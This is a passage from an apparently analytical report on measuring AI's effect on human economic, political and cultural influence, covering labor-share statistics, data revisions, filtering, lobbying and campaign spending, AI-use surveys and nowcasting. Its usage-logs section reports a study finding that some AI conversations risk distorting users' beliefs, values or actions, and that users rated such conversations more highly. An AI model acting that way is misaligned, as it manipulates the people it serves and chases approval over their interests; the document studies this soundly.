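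How much housing and depreciation affect the labor share depends on the series. Matthew Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, found that after subtracting depreciation, the long-run rise in capital's share comes from housing. The BLS series already excludes owner-occupied homes. GDI includes the rent that homeowners would pay themselves, which is about 3.6% of the total, and removing it would raise the second-quarter compensation share from 50.4% to 52.3%. Depreciation is almost 17% of GDI.

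DiSalvo and York combine several of these objections. They put employees' share of net income at about 69% in the late 1940s, 75% in the 1970s and 68.3% now, and call this a "round trip". They calculate that capital's share is between 22.6% and 31.7%, depending on how self-employment income is allocated, far below the 47% implied by headlines. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, adds that dividends and interest grew by only 52% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages grew by 68%. This point is weaker than it looks because undistributed profits, which also belong to shareholders, grew by 168%.

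No defender of the BLS series seems to have answered the Tax Foundation's figures directly. Bernstein argues that the decline remains after correction for tax relabeling, and that it has continued through low unemployment, which used to raise labor's share by giving workers more bargaining power. DiSalvo and York's own numbers give Bernstein some support. Employees' share of net income has fallen by almost 7 percentage points since the 1970s, and the share that clearly goes to capital has risen from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%. The 1940s precedent is a good reply to claims of a record low, but a model that starts in the 2020s needs data on how the share is changing now.

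The net measure is probably the better guide to living standards, but the gross one may suit this model better. If firms spend a growing part of their income replacing worn-out servers, they are producing more for each other and less for households, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

### Sampling error, revision and bias

These disputes concern only one kind of error, and a filter needs to treat each kind differently. A fuller version of the operator is

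y(t) = 54 − 50e(t) + b(t) + r(t) + s(t)

Here s is sampling error. For example, BLS uses a household survey to estimate the hours of the self-employed, and a different sample would have given a slightly different estimate. The term r is the part of the error that the agency will correct when fuller data arrive. The term b is definitional bias, the gap between what the series measures and what the model means by labor's share, and collecting more data will not remove it.

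Revision removes some sampling error, so s should include only the sampling error that remains in the mature figure. Otherwise the modeler will count the removed part twice. If s and r are independent, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 points, the error in a first estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 points, excluding any bias. The 0.3 is a guess, but recent revisions give a rough idea of r.

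| Quarter | Earlier figure | Later figure | Revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 53.8% (January 2026) | 54.3% (August 2026) | +0.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 54.4% (May 2026) | 54.1% (August 2026) | −0.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1% (May 2026) | 53.7% (June 2026) | −0.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% (August 2026) | 52.8% (September 2026) | −0.1 |

The January figure comes from Fortune (2026), the May figures from the blogger neilsethi's *Productivity*, and the June and September figures from Crosby. The later figures for 2025 are calculated backward from 52.9%, using the growth rates of pay, prices and productivity in the August release. The typical revision is a little under 0.4 percentage points, though four revisions over a few months are too few for a precise estimate.

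Most of the upward revision for the third quarter of 2025 came from higher estimates of pay. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that hourly compensation had grown at an annual rate of 2.9%. By August, it had revised that figure to 6.2%. Over one quarter, the difference raises the labor share by about 0.4 percentage points.

### News and noise

Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise*, distinguished two kinds of error in first estimates. If the error is noise, the first estimate equals the true value plus an unrelated mistake, so first estimates vary more than the truth does, and an unusually low one will tend to be revised up. If the error is news, the first estimate is already the best possible from the available data, and the truth differs from it only by something nobody could have predicted. A modeler can tell them apart by regressing past revisions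 on first estimates, which gives a negative slope for noise and a slope of zero for news. Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to US gross national product were mostly news, but the labor share needs to be tested separately.

The right update depends on whether the error is noise or news. In the earlier example, the forecast was 54.0% and the published figure was 52.8%. If the error is noise, the usual Kalman gain of 0.8 is right and the estimate moves to 53.04%. This gain implies that a first figure one point below the forecast will later rise by 0.2 points on average. If the error is news, and the model has no information that the agency lacked, the estimate should move to 52.8%. The standard filter is wrong in this case because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the state, while a news error is a part of the true value that the agency hasn't seen yet.

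Revisions can also be biased in one direction. The think tank CEPR reports that later releases almost always raise the estimate of income. Regular upward revisions are neither news nor zero-mean noise, and the simplest correction is to add the average past revision to each new figure.

Jan Jacobs and Simon van Norden (2011), in *Modeling data revisions*, put news and noise into one state-space model. They treat successive estimates for the same quarter as separate readings of one true value, each with its own news and noise, and estimate the true value, news and noise together. Joint estimation also prevents double counting. The figures of 52.9% and 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026 rest on mostly the same data, so a filter that treated them as independent readings would understate the uncertainty in its estimate.

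### Testing on vintages

A vintage is a data series as it stood on a given publication date. Mixing vintages can reverse the direction of a trend. In January, BLS reported a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, and in May it reported another record low, of 54.1%, for the first quarter of 2026. The agency told Talking Points Memo that it had revised the earlier figure. Comparing the two headline numbers would suggest that the share rose between those quarters, although it fell within each vintage.

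Revisions also change figures from years earlier. The Federal Reserve's *IMA Tables* (2026), published in January, imply a compensation share of 51.9% for 2024. By late September, *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026), from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave 51.4% for 2024 and 50.9% for 2025. The revision to the 2024 figure was as large as the decline from 2024 to 2025.

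The growth rates in the August release imply that the BLS share fell by 3.3% (about 1.8 points) in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In November, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) showed a fall of 1.8% (about one point) over the same year. Under the invented operator above, this difference lowers the implied rise in e from 0.036 to about 0.02. A modeler who attributed the whole fall to AI would have had to cut the estimate of u almost in half within three months, even though society had not changed.

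A modeler who tests a filter on past data has to limit it at each date to the figures that agencies had published by then. When the test reaches January 2026, the filter should get 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, even though 54.3% later looked closer to the truth. If the test uses today's series throughout, the filter benefits from corrections that nobody had at the time, and its errors will look smaller than they would be in practice. The modeler should also decide beforehand which vintage counts as the right answer, for example the figure published a year after the quarter ends. Such a test is laborious but possible, because BLS keeps its old releases online.

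### Estimating a bias as an extra state

Definitional bias survives every revision, but a filter can carry it as one more unknown. The modeler adds b to the state, with its own equation:

b(t+1) = b(t) + ω(t)

where ω (omega) is a small random change that lets the bias wander. Suppose that the forecast share is again 54.0% with a variance of 1.0, that the bias starts at zero with a variance of 0.25, and that the remaining observation error also has a variance of 0.25. The published figure of 52.8% gives an innovation of −1.2 points, and the filter divides it in proportion to the variances:

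true share: −1.2 × 1.0 / 1.5 = −0.8

bias: −1.2 × 0.25 / 1.5 = −0.2

The filter attributes the remaining −0.2 to passing error. The estimate of the share moves to 53.2% instead of 53.04%, with a standard deviation of 0.58 instead of 0.45. The larger standard deviation is appropriate because some of the surprise may come from the definition.

The prior variances alone determine this division. With a single series, a rise of 0.02 in e explains a one-point fall in y exactly as well as a one-point fall in b does. A second series with a different bias helps, because subtracting one series from the other shows how their biases differ, but the subtraction also cancels any bias they share. The BLS series and the compensation share both take employee pay from the national accounts and treat software as an investment, so comparing them can't settle the dispute over intellectual property.

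Waiting doesn't help with a shared bias either. If N readings of a steady quantity have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and also share one bias with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of their average is

0.25 / N + 0.25

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. After ten years of quarterly data, N is 40 and the true standard deviation of the average is 0.51 points. A filter that ignored the bias would give 0.08 points, and this figure would keep shrinking with more data even though the estimate was centered on the wrong value.

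A constant bias is fairly harmless here because it shifts the level of the share without affecting its changes. The modeler can include it in the starting value of 54. A drifting bias is worse because it looks like a change in society. If the treatment of self-employment has taken 2.6 points off the BLS series since 1990, the bias has grown by about 0.07 points a year. Over a decade, a steady drift at that rate adds up to 0.7 points, while a random walk with yearly steps of that size would typically move only 0.2. The modeler should therefore add the drift rate as another unknown, with a prior based on the disputes over measurement.

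A drift of 0.7 points is also large compared with the effect of the couplings. After ten years with u = 0.01, the labor shares of a society with couplings of 0.08 and one with couplings of 0.12 would differ by less than 0.1 points. The series can help to estimate u if the modeler accounts for the other causes of the decline. An estimate of the loop gain from this series would mostly reflect how BLS treats the self-employed.

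## Measuring political influence and reliance on AI

The labor share can help estimate u, AI's outside push on the economy, but the feedback loop also runs through politics and culture. No statistical agency publishes an index of how much influence citizens have over either, so modelers have to use data collected for other purposes, such as lobbying reports, campaign donations, surveys and logs of conversations with AI systems. Most of these measure how much companies spend or how often people use AI. Modelers need further assumptions to estimate p and c, the indices of lost political and cultural influence, from them.

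### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government report their spending every quarter, about three weeks after the quarter ends. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Lobbying is one way to turn economic power into political power, so these quarterly figures could inform k2, the coupling from the economy to politics.

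The growth rate depends heavily on which companies are included. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), up from $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Adding Meta to the other three cuts annual growth from nearly 60% to about 28%. The contrast was sharper in the second quarter, when the two AI developers had a 23% quarterly rise and a group of seven large technology companies had almost no change (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

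Large companies also lobby on taxes, trade and privacy. Their reports list the issues but don't divide the spending among them, and Henshall (2024) noted in TIME that the exact amount spent on AI lobbying is unknown. Some analysts instead count lobbying by issue, across all clients. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, put AI-related lobbying revenue at more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026.

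| Count | Whose lobbying | Amount | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| POGO | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | $7.5 million (Q3 2026) | Up nearly 60% in a year |
| POGO plus Gold | The same three and Meta | $13.4 million (Q3 2026) | Up about 28% in a year |
| Stan | OpenAI and Anthropic | $3.17 million (Q2 2026) | Up 23% in a quarter |
| Stan | Seven large technology companies | $21.25 million (Q2 2026) | Flat over the quarter |
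| Oprysko | Any client, AI-related work only | $53 million (Q1 2026) | Up 36% in a year |

Counting lobbying by issue also includes groups that stand to lose from AI. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. A rise in the total can therefore come from AI's opponents as well as the companies that sell it.

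Trade associations are another channel of political influence. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts lobbyists whose filings mention AI, and the US Chamber of Commerce had the most in 2025, with 91. A list limited to AI companies would miss all of them. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers associations as well as 11 companies, and its total for the first quarter of 2026 was $20 million. Headcounts avoid some of the problems with spending totals, but they also depend on which lobbyists are included. Fortune (2026) counted 86 Meta lobbyists in early 2026, while Public Citizen found 55 who worked on AI for Meta in 2025.

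Even lobbying totals for the same companies differ. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's company figures add up to $4.42 million. For the third quarter, POGO reports $7.5 million, while 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) reports nearly $6 million. Double counting may explain the gap, since a company's own report includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same payments separately. The two lower figures imply growth of about a third in one quarter, compared with POGO's 22%. A modeler has to pick one method and apply it to every quarter.

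### Campaign money

Lobbying also makes up a smaller share of the AI industry's political spending than election donations do. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and dark money groups don't disclose their donors. By comparison, the three companies POGO covered have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

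The donors include individuals such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, whose personal gifts never appear in a company's lobbying report. Any total of known donations is a lower bound because some gifts are not disclosed.

Campaign money also follows the electoral calendar. It will almost certainly fall in 2027, and if the filter treats it as a direct measurement of p, the drop will look like citizens regaining influence. To correct for this, the modeler can either add a term for the election cycle to the observation operator or compare each midterm with the previous one, though the second option gives only one comparison every four years.

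### Companies that lobby for regulation

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC, while urging Congress to regulate AI, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". If the $180 million includes Anthropic's donation, more than a fifth of the total came from a company that wants more rules.

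If all the other donors opposed regulation, subtracting one side from the other would leave $100 million instead of $180 million. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) sorts federal election filings into two sides in this way, which is useful for predicting whether a bill will pass. But p is about citizens' influence, which citizens can lose even if neither of two opposing groups of companies prevails. The gross total may therefore be the better indicator for p.

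The motives for lobbying are also in dispute. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat whom Earle interviewed, said a company can benefit from regulation because it hinders competitors. Some lobbying has little to do with regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, said the industry was also seeking government policies that support it.

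### Why spending is not influence

The coupling k2 combines two effects: how much companies' spending rises when people lose economic influence, and how much political influence people lose when that spending rises. Suppose e rises by 0.1, lobbying grows by 50% as a result, and the extra lobbying raises p by 0.008. Then k2 is 0.08. If the extra lobbying were less persuasive and raised p by only 0.002, k2 would be 0.02. The lobbying reports would be the same in both cases, so spending data can help estimate only the first effect.

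Some evidence suggests that the second effect can be weak. Groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who ran for Congress, but he lost to a candidate who had help from rival AI companies.

Companies also spend more on lobbying when they are losing politically. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic's spending grew during a conflict with the government. POGO links the wider rise to public criticism of AI and the prospect of regulation, with at least 99 AI-related bills before Congress. If voters responded to economic losses by reclaiming political influence, k2 would be negative, but lobbying might still rise as it would if k2 were positive. The lobbying series therefore can't establish even the sign of k2 without a separate measure of how threatened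 companies feel.

Measuring political influence requires data on what governments do. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes with what average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups wanted. After accounting for the other groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent effect. The data end in 2002, so they can't show what AI has changed, but an updated version of the study would measure p far more directly than lobbying does.

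### Surveys of AI use

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford runs a yearly survey on AI and information. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) adds Australia, Finland and Norway to the six countries covered in each of the previous two years. Simon specifies that some of the 2026 results are for the original six, but describes the 38% only as a figure "across countries". If it is a nine-country average, and use is 10 points higher in the three new countries than in the others, the change of countries accounts for 3.3 points of the 14-point rise. Most of the increase would remain, but a modeler should use the six-country figures for every year.

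The wording matters as well, because "getting information" covers several activities, including researching a topic (24%), asking for advice (20%) and answering factual questions (18%). Only 9% used AI for news. These activities probably affect culture differently. Someone who asks AI how to vote may be giving up some influence, unlike someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol.

Use means that a person consulted an AI system. Reliance means that the person would struggle without it or has stopped using the alternatives. Deference means that the person accepts its answer over their own judgment. The 38% figure measures use. The survey also has some evidence of reliance, since people who use AI for information say they use search engines and news less. The closest question to deference is about trust. Among people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, which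 is roughly 13% or 14% of all respondents.

Trust is a poor measure of deference, since people can trust a source and still check it. Answers about trust also vary between surveys. Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives 44% for active users, from the same institute's larger, separate Digital News Report survey. The two surveys agree much more closely on the share of people who get news from AI each week, at 9% and 10%. An experiment that gave people wrong answers and counted how many accepted them would measure deference better than either survey.

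These distinctions affect the coupling estimates. Suppose a modeler treated the share of people using AI for information as a direct measure of c. That share rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the equation c(t+1) = 0.9 c(t) + k3 p(t) would require k3 p to be 0.38 − 0.216 = 0.164. If p were 0.05, k3 would have to be about 3.3, roughly 40 times the panel's best guess of 0.08. The share probably rose because the products became better and easier to find, which has nothing to do with politics. The culture equation therefore needs its own external input, like u in the economic equation. With this extra unknown, a few annual surveys would provide very little information about k3.

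### AI answers inside search engines

Many people now get AI answers without asking for them. Simon reports that 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers in search results in the past week. The survey counts this exposure separately from the 38%, and the overlap between the two groups is unknown, so anywhere from 57% to 95% of respondents could be in at least one of them.

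Merging the two series would be a mistake, because a search company can raise exposure overnight by showing AI answers for more queries, even if nobody's habits change. Survey respondents also have to notice that an answer came from AI and remember it later. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) warns that such surveys depend on people's own understanding and recall, and can disagree with tracking data.

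The Pew Research Center (2025) avoided this problem by recording the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared, compared with 15% without one, and they clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1%. These clicks come closer to measuring deference than the survey answers because they show how often people looked further. However, we can't tell from them whether anyone believed the summary, and some people probably stopped there because it gave them all they needed.

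### Usage logs

AI companies' usage logs are far more detailed than any survey. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that by July 2025 about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each on average. A survey would count someone who sent one message the same as someone who sent 200. But each company's logs cover only its own product, so a user who moves to a competitor disappears from them.

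Researchers can also use logs to study what happens within a conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could disempower the user. They looked for three kinds of distortion, in which a user might come to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that isn't really their own, or act against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that the AI wrote in full.

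Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

Sampling error is negligible in a study of this size. A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,150 flagged conversations, with a standard error of about 3%. Classifier mistakes matter much more. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000, it would produce about 750 false cases, or 65% of all those flagged. Collecting more conversations next year wouldn't reduce this error, because the same classifier would make the same kind of mistake.

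A rate per conversation is also hard to convert into a rate per person. Someone with ten conversations a week has 520 a year, and at 1 in 1,300 the chance of at least one severe case would be about a third if the cases were independent. They probably aren't, since a small number of vulnerable users may account for many of them. Far fewer people would then be affected, but each more often. The study also measures only the potential for harm, because the researchers mostly couldn't see what users did afterward.

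Sharma, McCain and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time, and that users rated conversations with more of it more highly. If companies train their systems to earn high ratings, commercial pressure could make the problem worse. That would be a direct effect of the economy on culture, which the three-index model doesn't include. The study is still the best available estimate of c, because it at least tries to measure lost influence. But outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement, because the logs belong to the company that sells the product.

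### Business adoption

Surveys of AI use by firms are most relevant to u, since a firm usually has to adopt AI before it can replace workers with it. The Census Bureau asks a large sample of US businesses about AI every two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI use in any business function, and the figure rose to roughly 17%. A filter with no record of the change in the question would have treated the rise as a sudden surge in adoption.

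Private companies reported much higher figures in the same period. The payments company Ramp found that about 45% of its business customers were paying for AI products. McKinsey's 2025 survey found that 88% of respondents worked for organizations that regularly used AI in at least one function. Ramp's customers are not typical American firms, and McKinsey's respondents often work for large companies around the world, while most of the businesses in the Census sample are small.

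Weighting by firm size can create a large gap by itself. In an economy with one 91-worker firm that uses AI and nine one-person firms that don't, 10% of firms have adopted AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that has. For u, the worker-weighted figure is more useful, because a large firm can replace more people. Neither figure measures how much work the AI does. A firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm of the same size that has automated its whole customer service department.

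### Composite indices

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose combining imperfect indicators into a single measure of how much power different actors have to shape the AI ecosystem. This covers an important part of the problem, since a few companies control much of the technology. But power over AI is narrower than influence over society. For example, citizens could lose influence to a government that uses AI built by many competing companies, and an index of disparity among AI companies might not change.

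Composite indices are useful for public debate but poorly suited to estimating couplings, because a rise in the index looks the same whether politics or culture moved first. The weights are another set of guesses, and a composite can hide opposite movements. If e rises by 0.03 while p falls by 0.03, an equally weighted index stays flat, even though the divergence may be the strongest evidence yet that voters are pushing back.

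Averaging also discards information when all the indices move in the same direction. In the earlier simulation of two societies with couplings of 0.08 and 0.12, the three indices differed after ten years by 0.001, 0.011 and 0.006. If each reading has an error of 0.01, the three year-10 readings together separate the societies by 1.3 standard errors. Their average separates them by only 1.0, because it gives the nearly useless economic reading as much weight as the political one. A filter can instead take each indicator separately, with its own error and observation operator.

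## Combining indicators that arrive late and at different intervals

In early December 2026, the newest US figures for the labor share and for lobbying covered the third quarter, and the newest figure for AI use came from an annual survey. Updating a filter only when every series reached the same date would mean always working with old data. Economists have the same problem with GDP, which the US government first publishes about a month after each quarter ends. They use nowcasting, which means estimating the present from whatever data are available.

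### Dynamic factor models

Central banks long made their nowcasts by combining judgment with bridge equations, small regressions that link one or a few monthly series to quarterly GDP. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, instead put about 200 monthly US series into one dynamic factor model. Such a model assumes that a few hidden factors drive most of the movement that the series share. With two factors, the equation for series i is

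y_i(t) = m_i + l_i1 f1(t) + l_i2 f2(t) + v_i(t)

Here m_i is the average of the series, f1 and f2 are the factors, and v_i is movement specific to that series. The loadings, l_i1 and l_i2, determine how strongly the series responds to each factor. A second equation makes this month's factors depend on last month's factors and on random shocks. This is a state-space model in which the factors are the state and the loadings are the observation operator. The nowcast comes from regressing GDP growth on the estimated factors. The sample began in 1982 and contained fewer than 100 quarters of GDP, too few to estimate a separate coefficient for each of 200 series.

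On any day, some series run up to the current month and others stop a month or two earlier, a pattern economists call a ragged edge. The model treats an unpublished figure as an observation with infinite error variance. That makes the Kalman gain zero, so the estimate stays at the forecast until the figure comes out.

Estimating the loadings is harder when there are gaps. Giannone and colleagues cut all the series off at the date where the slowest one ended, estimated the loadings from that complete block, and then ran the filter on the full data. This would work badly for AI-era indicators, because a complete block that included a survey with three annual readings would contain almost no data. Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno (2010) developed an alternative that works with any pattern of gaps. It starts with guessed parameters, uses them to estimate the factors and their uncertainty, re-estimates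 the parameters from the result, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The method can handle a series that starts late, but a series with only three readings still provides little information.

Giannone and colleagues tested their model on the years 1995 to 2004. Its estimates of current-quarter growth were more accurate than assuming constant growth, and compared well with professional forecasters' estimates. Beyond the current quarter, neither the model nor the professionals beat the constant-growth assumption. The test recreated the publication calendar but used figures collected in March 2005, so the model had the benefit of later revisions.

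### Mixed frequencies

In 2003, Roberto Mariano and Yasutomo Murasawa put monthly and quarterly series into one model by treating each quarterly figure as an average of monthly states. For a level such as the labor share, the quarterly figure is roughly the mean of three monthly values. Growth rates are less simple because they compare the average of one quarter with the average of the previous one, so five monthly growth rates matter:

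quarterly growth = [g(t) + 2g(t−1) + 3g(t−2) + 2g(t−3) + g(t−4)] / 9

Here g(t) is growth in the last month of the quarter, and all rates are annualized. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses the same weights in its nowcast, as Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) explain in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*. Suppose output grows at an annual rate of 9% in one month and is flat in all the others. If that month is the first of the quarter, it adds 3 percentage points to the quarter's growth. If it is the last, it adds 1 point to that quarter's growth and 2 points to the next quarter's.

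The three-index model has a yearly step, which must be converted to a quarterly step to use quarterly data as they arrive. Quarterly damping of 2.6% leaves a factor of 0.974. With every yearly coupling at 0.08, the growth factor is 0.98 a year, or 0.98^(1/4) = 0.995 a quarter, so each quarterly coupling is 0.995 − 0.974 = 0.021. An annual survey supplies a reading in one quarter out of four, and the filter treats the readings for the other three as missing.

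Mixed-data-sampling (MIDAS) regressions do without the hidden state and relate series of different frequencies directly. An ordinary regression of the quarterly labor share on 13 weekly figures for job postings would need 13 coefficients. A MIDAS regression makes the weights follow a smooth curve with only two parameters, such as

w(j) = exp(θ1 j + θ2 j²) / (sum of the same expression over all 13 weeks)

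where j is the number of weeks before the end of the quarter. Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, combined MIDAS with machine learning to nowcast GDP in 19 euro-area countries from official statistics and daily news. They prove that adding up country nowcasts from a pooled regression beats nowcasting the euro-area total directly, because the estimation error is smaller.

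A MIDAS regression needs past values of whatever it predicts, so it could nowcast the labor share but not the political index p, which nobody publishes. According to *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025), factor models remain competitive with machine learning when the ragged edge is a central problem and the indicators' common movement is strong and reasonably stable. AI-era indicators have a ragged edge, but the relationships among them may well change as the technology does, which would make factor models less suitable.

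### Decomposing a change into news

A nowcast that moves from one week to the next needs an explanation. In a linear model with fixed parameters and no revisions to old data, the explanation is a sum over the week's releases:

change in nowcast = sum of weight × (published figure − forecast figure)

The difference in brackets, between the released figure and the model's forecast of it, is the innovation, which nowcasters call news. A strong figure doesn't change the estimate if the model had already forecast it. In the week to January 20, 2023, for example, the New York Fed's model lowered its estimate because retail sales and industrial production were weaker than forecast. That estimate may be a later reconstruction rather than a live one, but the arithmetic is the same.

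The order of publication affects how much new information each series adds. Giannone and colleagues found that the Philadelphia Fed's business survey greatly reduced uncertainty, largely because it was the first release with data on the current month. Industrial production, a direct measure of output, added almost nothing because it came out later. If two series always move together, only the first to appear adds new information, so an indicator can have a small weight and still be informative.

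Revised data and re-estimated parameters can also change a nowcast. Almuzara and colleagues attribute 19% of their model's movement in 2021 and 2022 to parameter revisions, up from about 6% in 2017–2019. A published estimate of human influence would need the same breakdown, because readers might otherwise mistake a change in the model for a change in society.

### The record of two central-bank nowcasts

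The New York Fed launched its Staff Nowcast, a dynamic factor model updated weekly, in April 2016. The pandemic caused such extreme swings in the data that the bank suspended publication in September 2021. It resumed two years later with a version that lets the size of shocks vary over time and allows for outliers. The new version also has a "COVID" factor that operates only from March to September 2020.

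Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what this version would have estimated with the data available at each date since 2006. Before the pandemic, its final estimates typically missed the first official figure by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the old model. From late 2020 to early 2023, the final estimates typically missed by 2.8 points, and those made a month earlier by 2.5. These results overstate how well the model would have done at the time, because its designers already knew what the pandemic had done to the data.

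In early May 2020, the model's reconstructed estimate of second-quarter output growth reached −143.1% at an annual rate, which is impossible because output can't fall by more than 100%. The final estimate recovered to −36.6%, but its 68% probability interval was far too narrow. The interval was only 2.8 points wide, and the first official figure, −32.9%, fell well outside it.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow model forecasts 13 components of GDP with bridge equations and adds them up, using factor-model techniques to fill in missing monthly data, according to the bank's *GDPNow* page. Its errors can be large. Its final estimate of GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.3%, as EconoTimes reported in *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026), while the official figure was 4.3% in late November.

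GDPNow's best-known failure began on February 28, 2025, when its estimate of first-quarter GDP growth fell from 2.3% to −1.5%. Pendered (2025), in *GDPNow*, traces much of the fall to gold, which owners were rushing into the United States before tariffs took effect. GDP calculations subtract imports because spending on foreign goods is not domestic production. Gold moved from a foreign vault to an American one adds nothing to the spending total, so official GDP largely excludes it. GDPNow subtracted the gold as though Americans had bought it to consume.

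The early trade report didn't list gold separately, so the model could not have removed it cleanly that day. Patrick Higgins, who built GDPNow, developed a version without gold, and the Atlanta Fed published both versions from March 6. Higgins (2025) calculated in *The Switch* that a full correction could add 3.6 points to estimated growth, though the two versions actually differed by little more than half that. On April 24, estimated growth was −2.5% in the original version and −0.4% in the corrected one, according to investingLive's *Atlanta GDPNow growth estimate adjusted for exports and imports of gold* (2025). The first official estimate showed a slight contraction, and the corrected version became the standard on April 30.

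A news decomposition would have attributed February's fall to trade, which was true but misleading, because the data were accurate and the observation operator was wrong. A societal model could make the same mistake if AI companies moved their lobbying from outside firms to their own staff and the operator counted only one of them.

### Data missing because of the 2025 government shutdown

From October 1 to November 12, 2025, a US government shutdown stopped much of the country's data collection. *Phantom Figures* (O'Trakoun, 2025) describes the missing October figures as historically unprecedented. The unemployment rate had come out every month since 1948 and the consumer price index (CPI) since 1921. The shutdown also delayed data on the labor share. The Productivity Institute reports that the productivity release containing it came out two months late for the third quarter of 2025.

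The Atlanta Fed kept to its schedule but skipped updates when no new monthly data had arrived. Its October 7 update, quoted in MishTalk's *GDP for 2025 Q3 May Be Delayed. What Are the Current Estimates?* (2025), used a single private survey and left its estimate of third-quarter growth at 3.8%. The New York Fed's estimate was 2.35% at the end of October, with a 50% interval from 1.32% to 3.41%, according to Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release*. Official growth was 4.3%, as 4lights notes in *GDP Nowcast*. That is above the New York Fed's interval, but an outcome should fall outside a 50% interval half the time, and one quarter isn't enough to tell which model is better.

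Forecasters also had to decide what to do about October's prices. In Liberty Street Economics' *Seeing Through the Shutdown's Missing Inflation Data* (2026), two New York Fed economists left October missing. The November price index could then reveal only the total change since September, so they rewrote the observation equation to match:

two-month change = October inflation + November inflation

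The filter estimated the two monthly rates from their sum and the rest of the data. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland instead filled the gap by using its model's own nowcast for October and assigning the rest of the two-month change to November, according to its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach* (2025). For two other measures, it assigned the same change to both months.

Filling a gap with a forecast is risky if a filter later treats the forecast as data. If a modeler in the earlier labor share example entered the forecast of 54.0% as though it were a published figure, the estimate would not change, but its standard deviation would fall from 1.0 to 0.45 even though no new data had arrived. Leaving the value missing avoids this false precision.

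The New York economists handled the gap correctly, but bad data after it still distorted their estimates. The November index lowered their estimate of that month's inflation from 0.23% to 0.12%, and December's data later erased the apparent slowdown. The way the statistical agency filled the gap was probably one cause of the misleading figures. Graham explains in *April Housing Inflation Data Fills in The Dots That Went Missing* that the agency had treated uncollected October rents as unchanged, which probably made housing inflation look too low for months.

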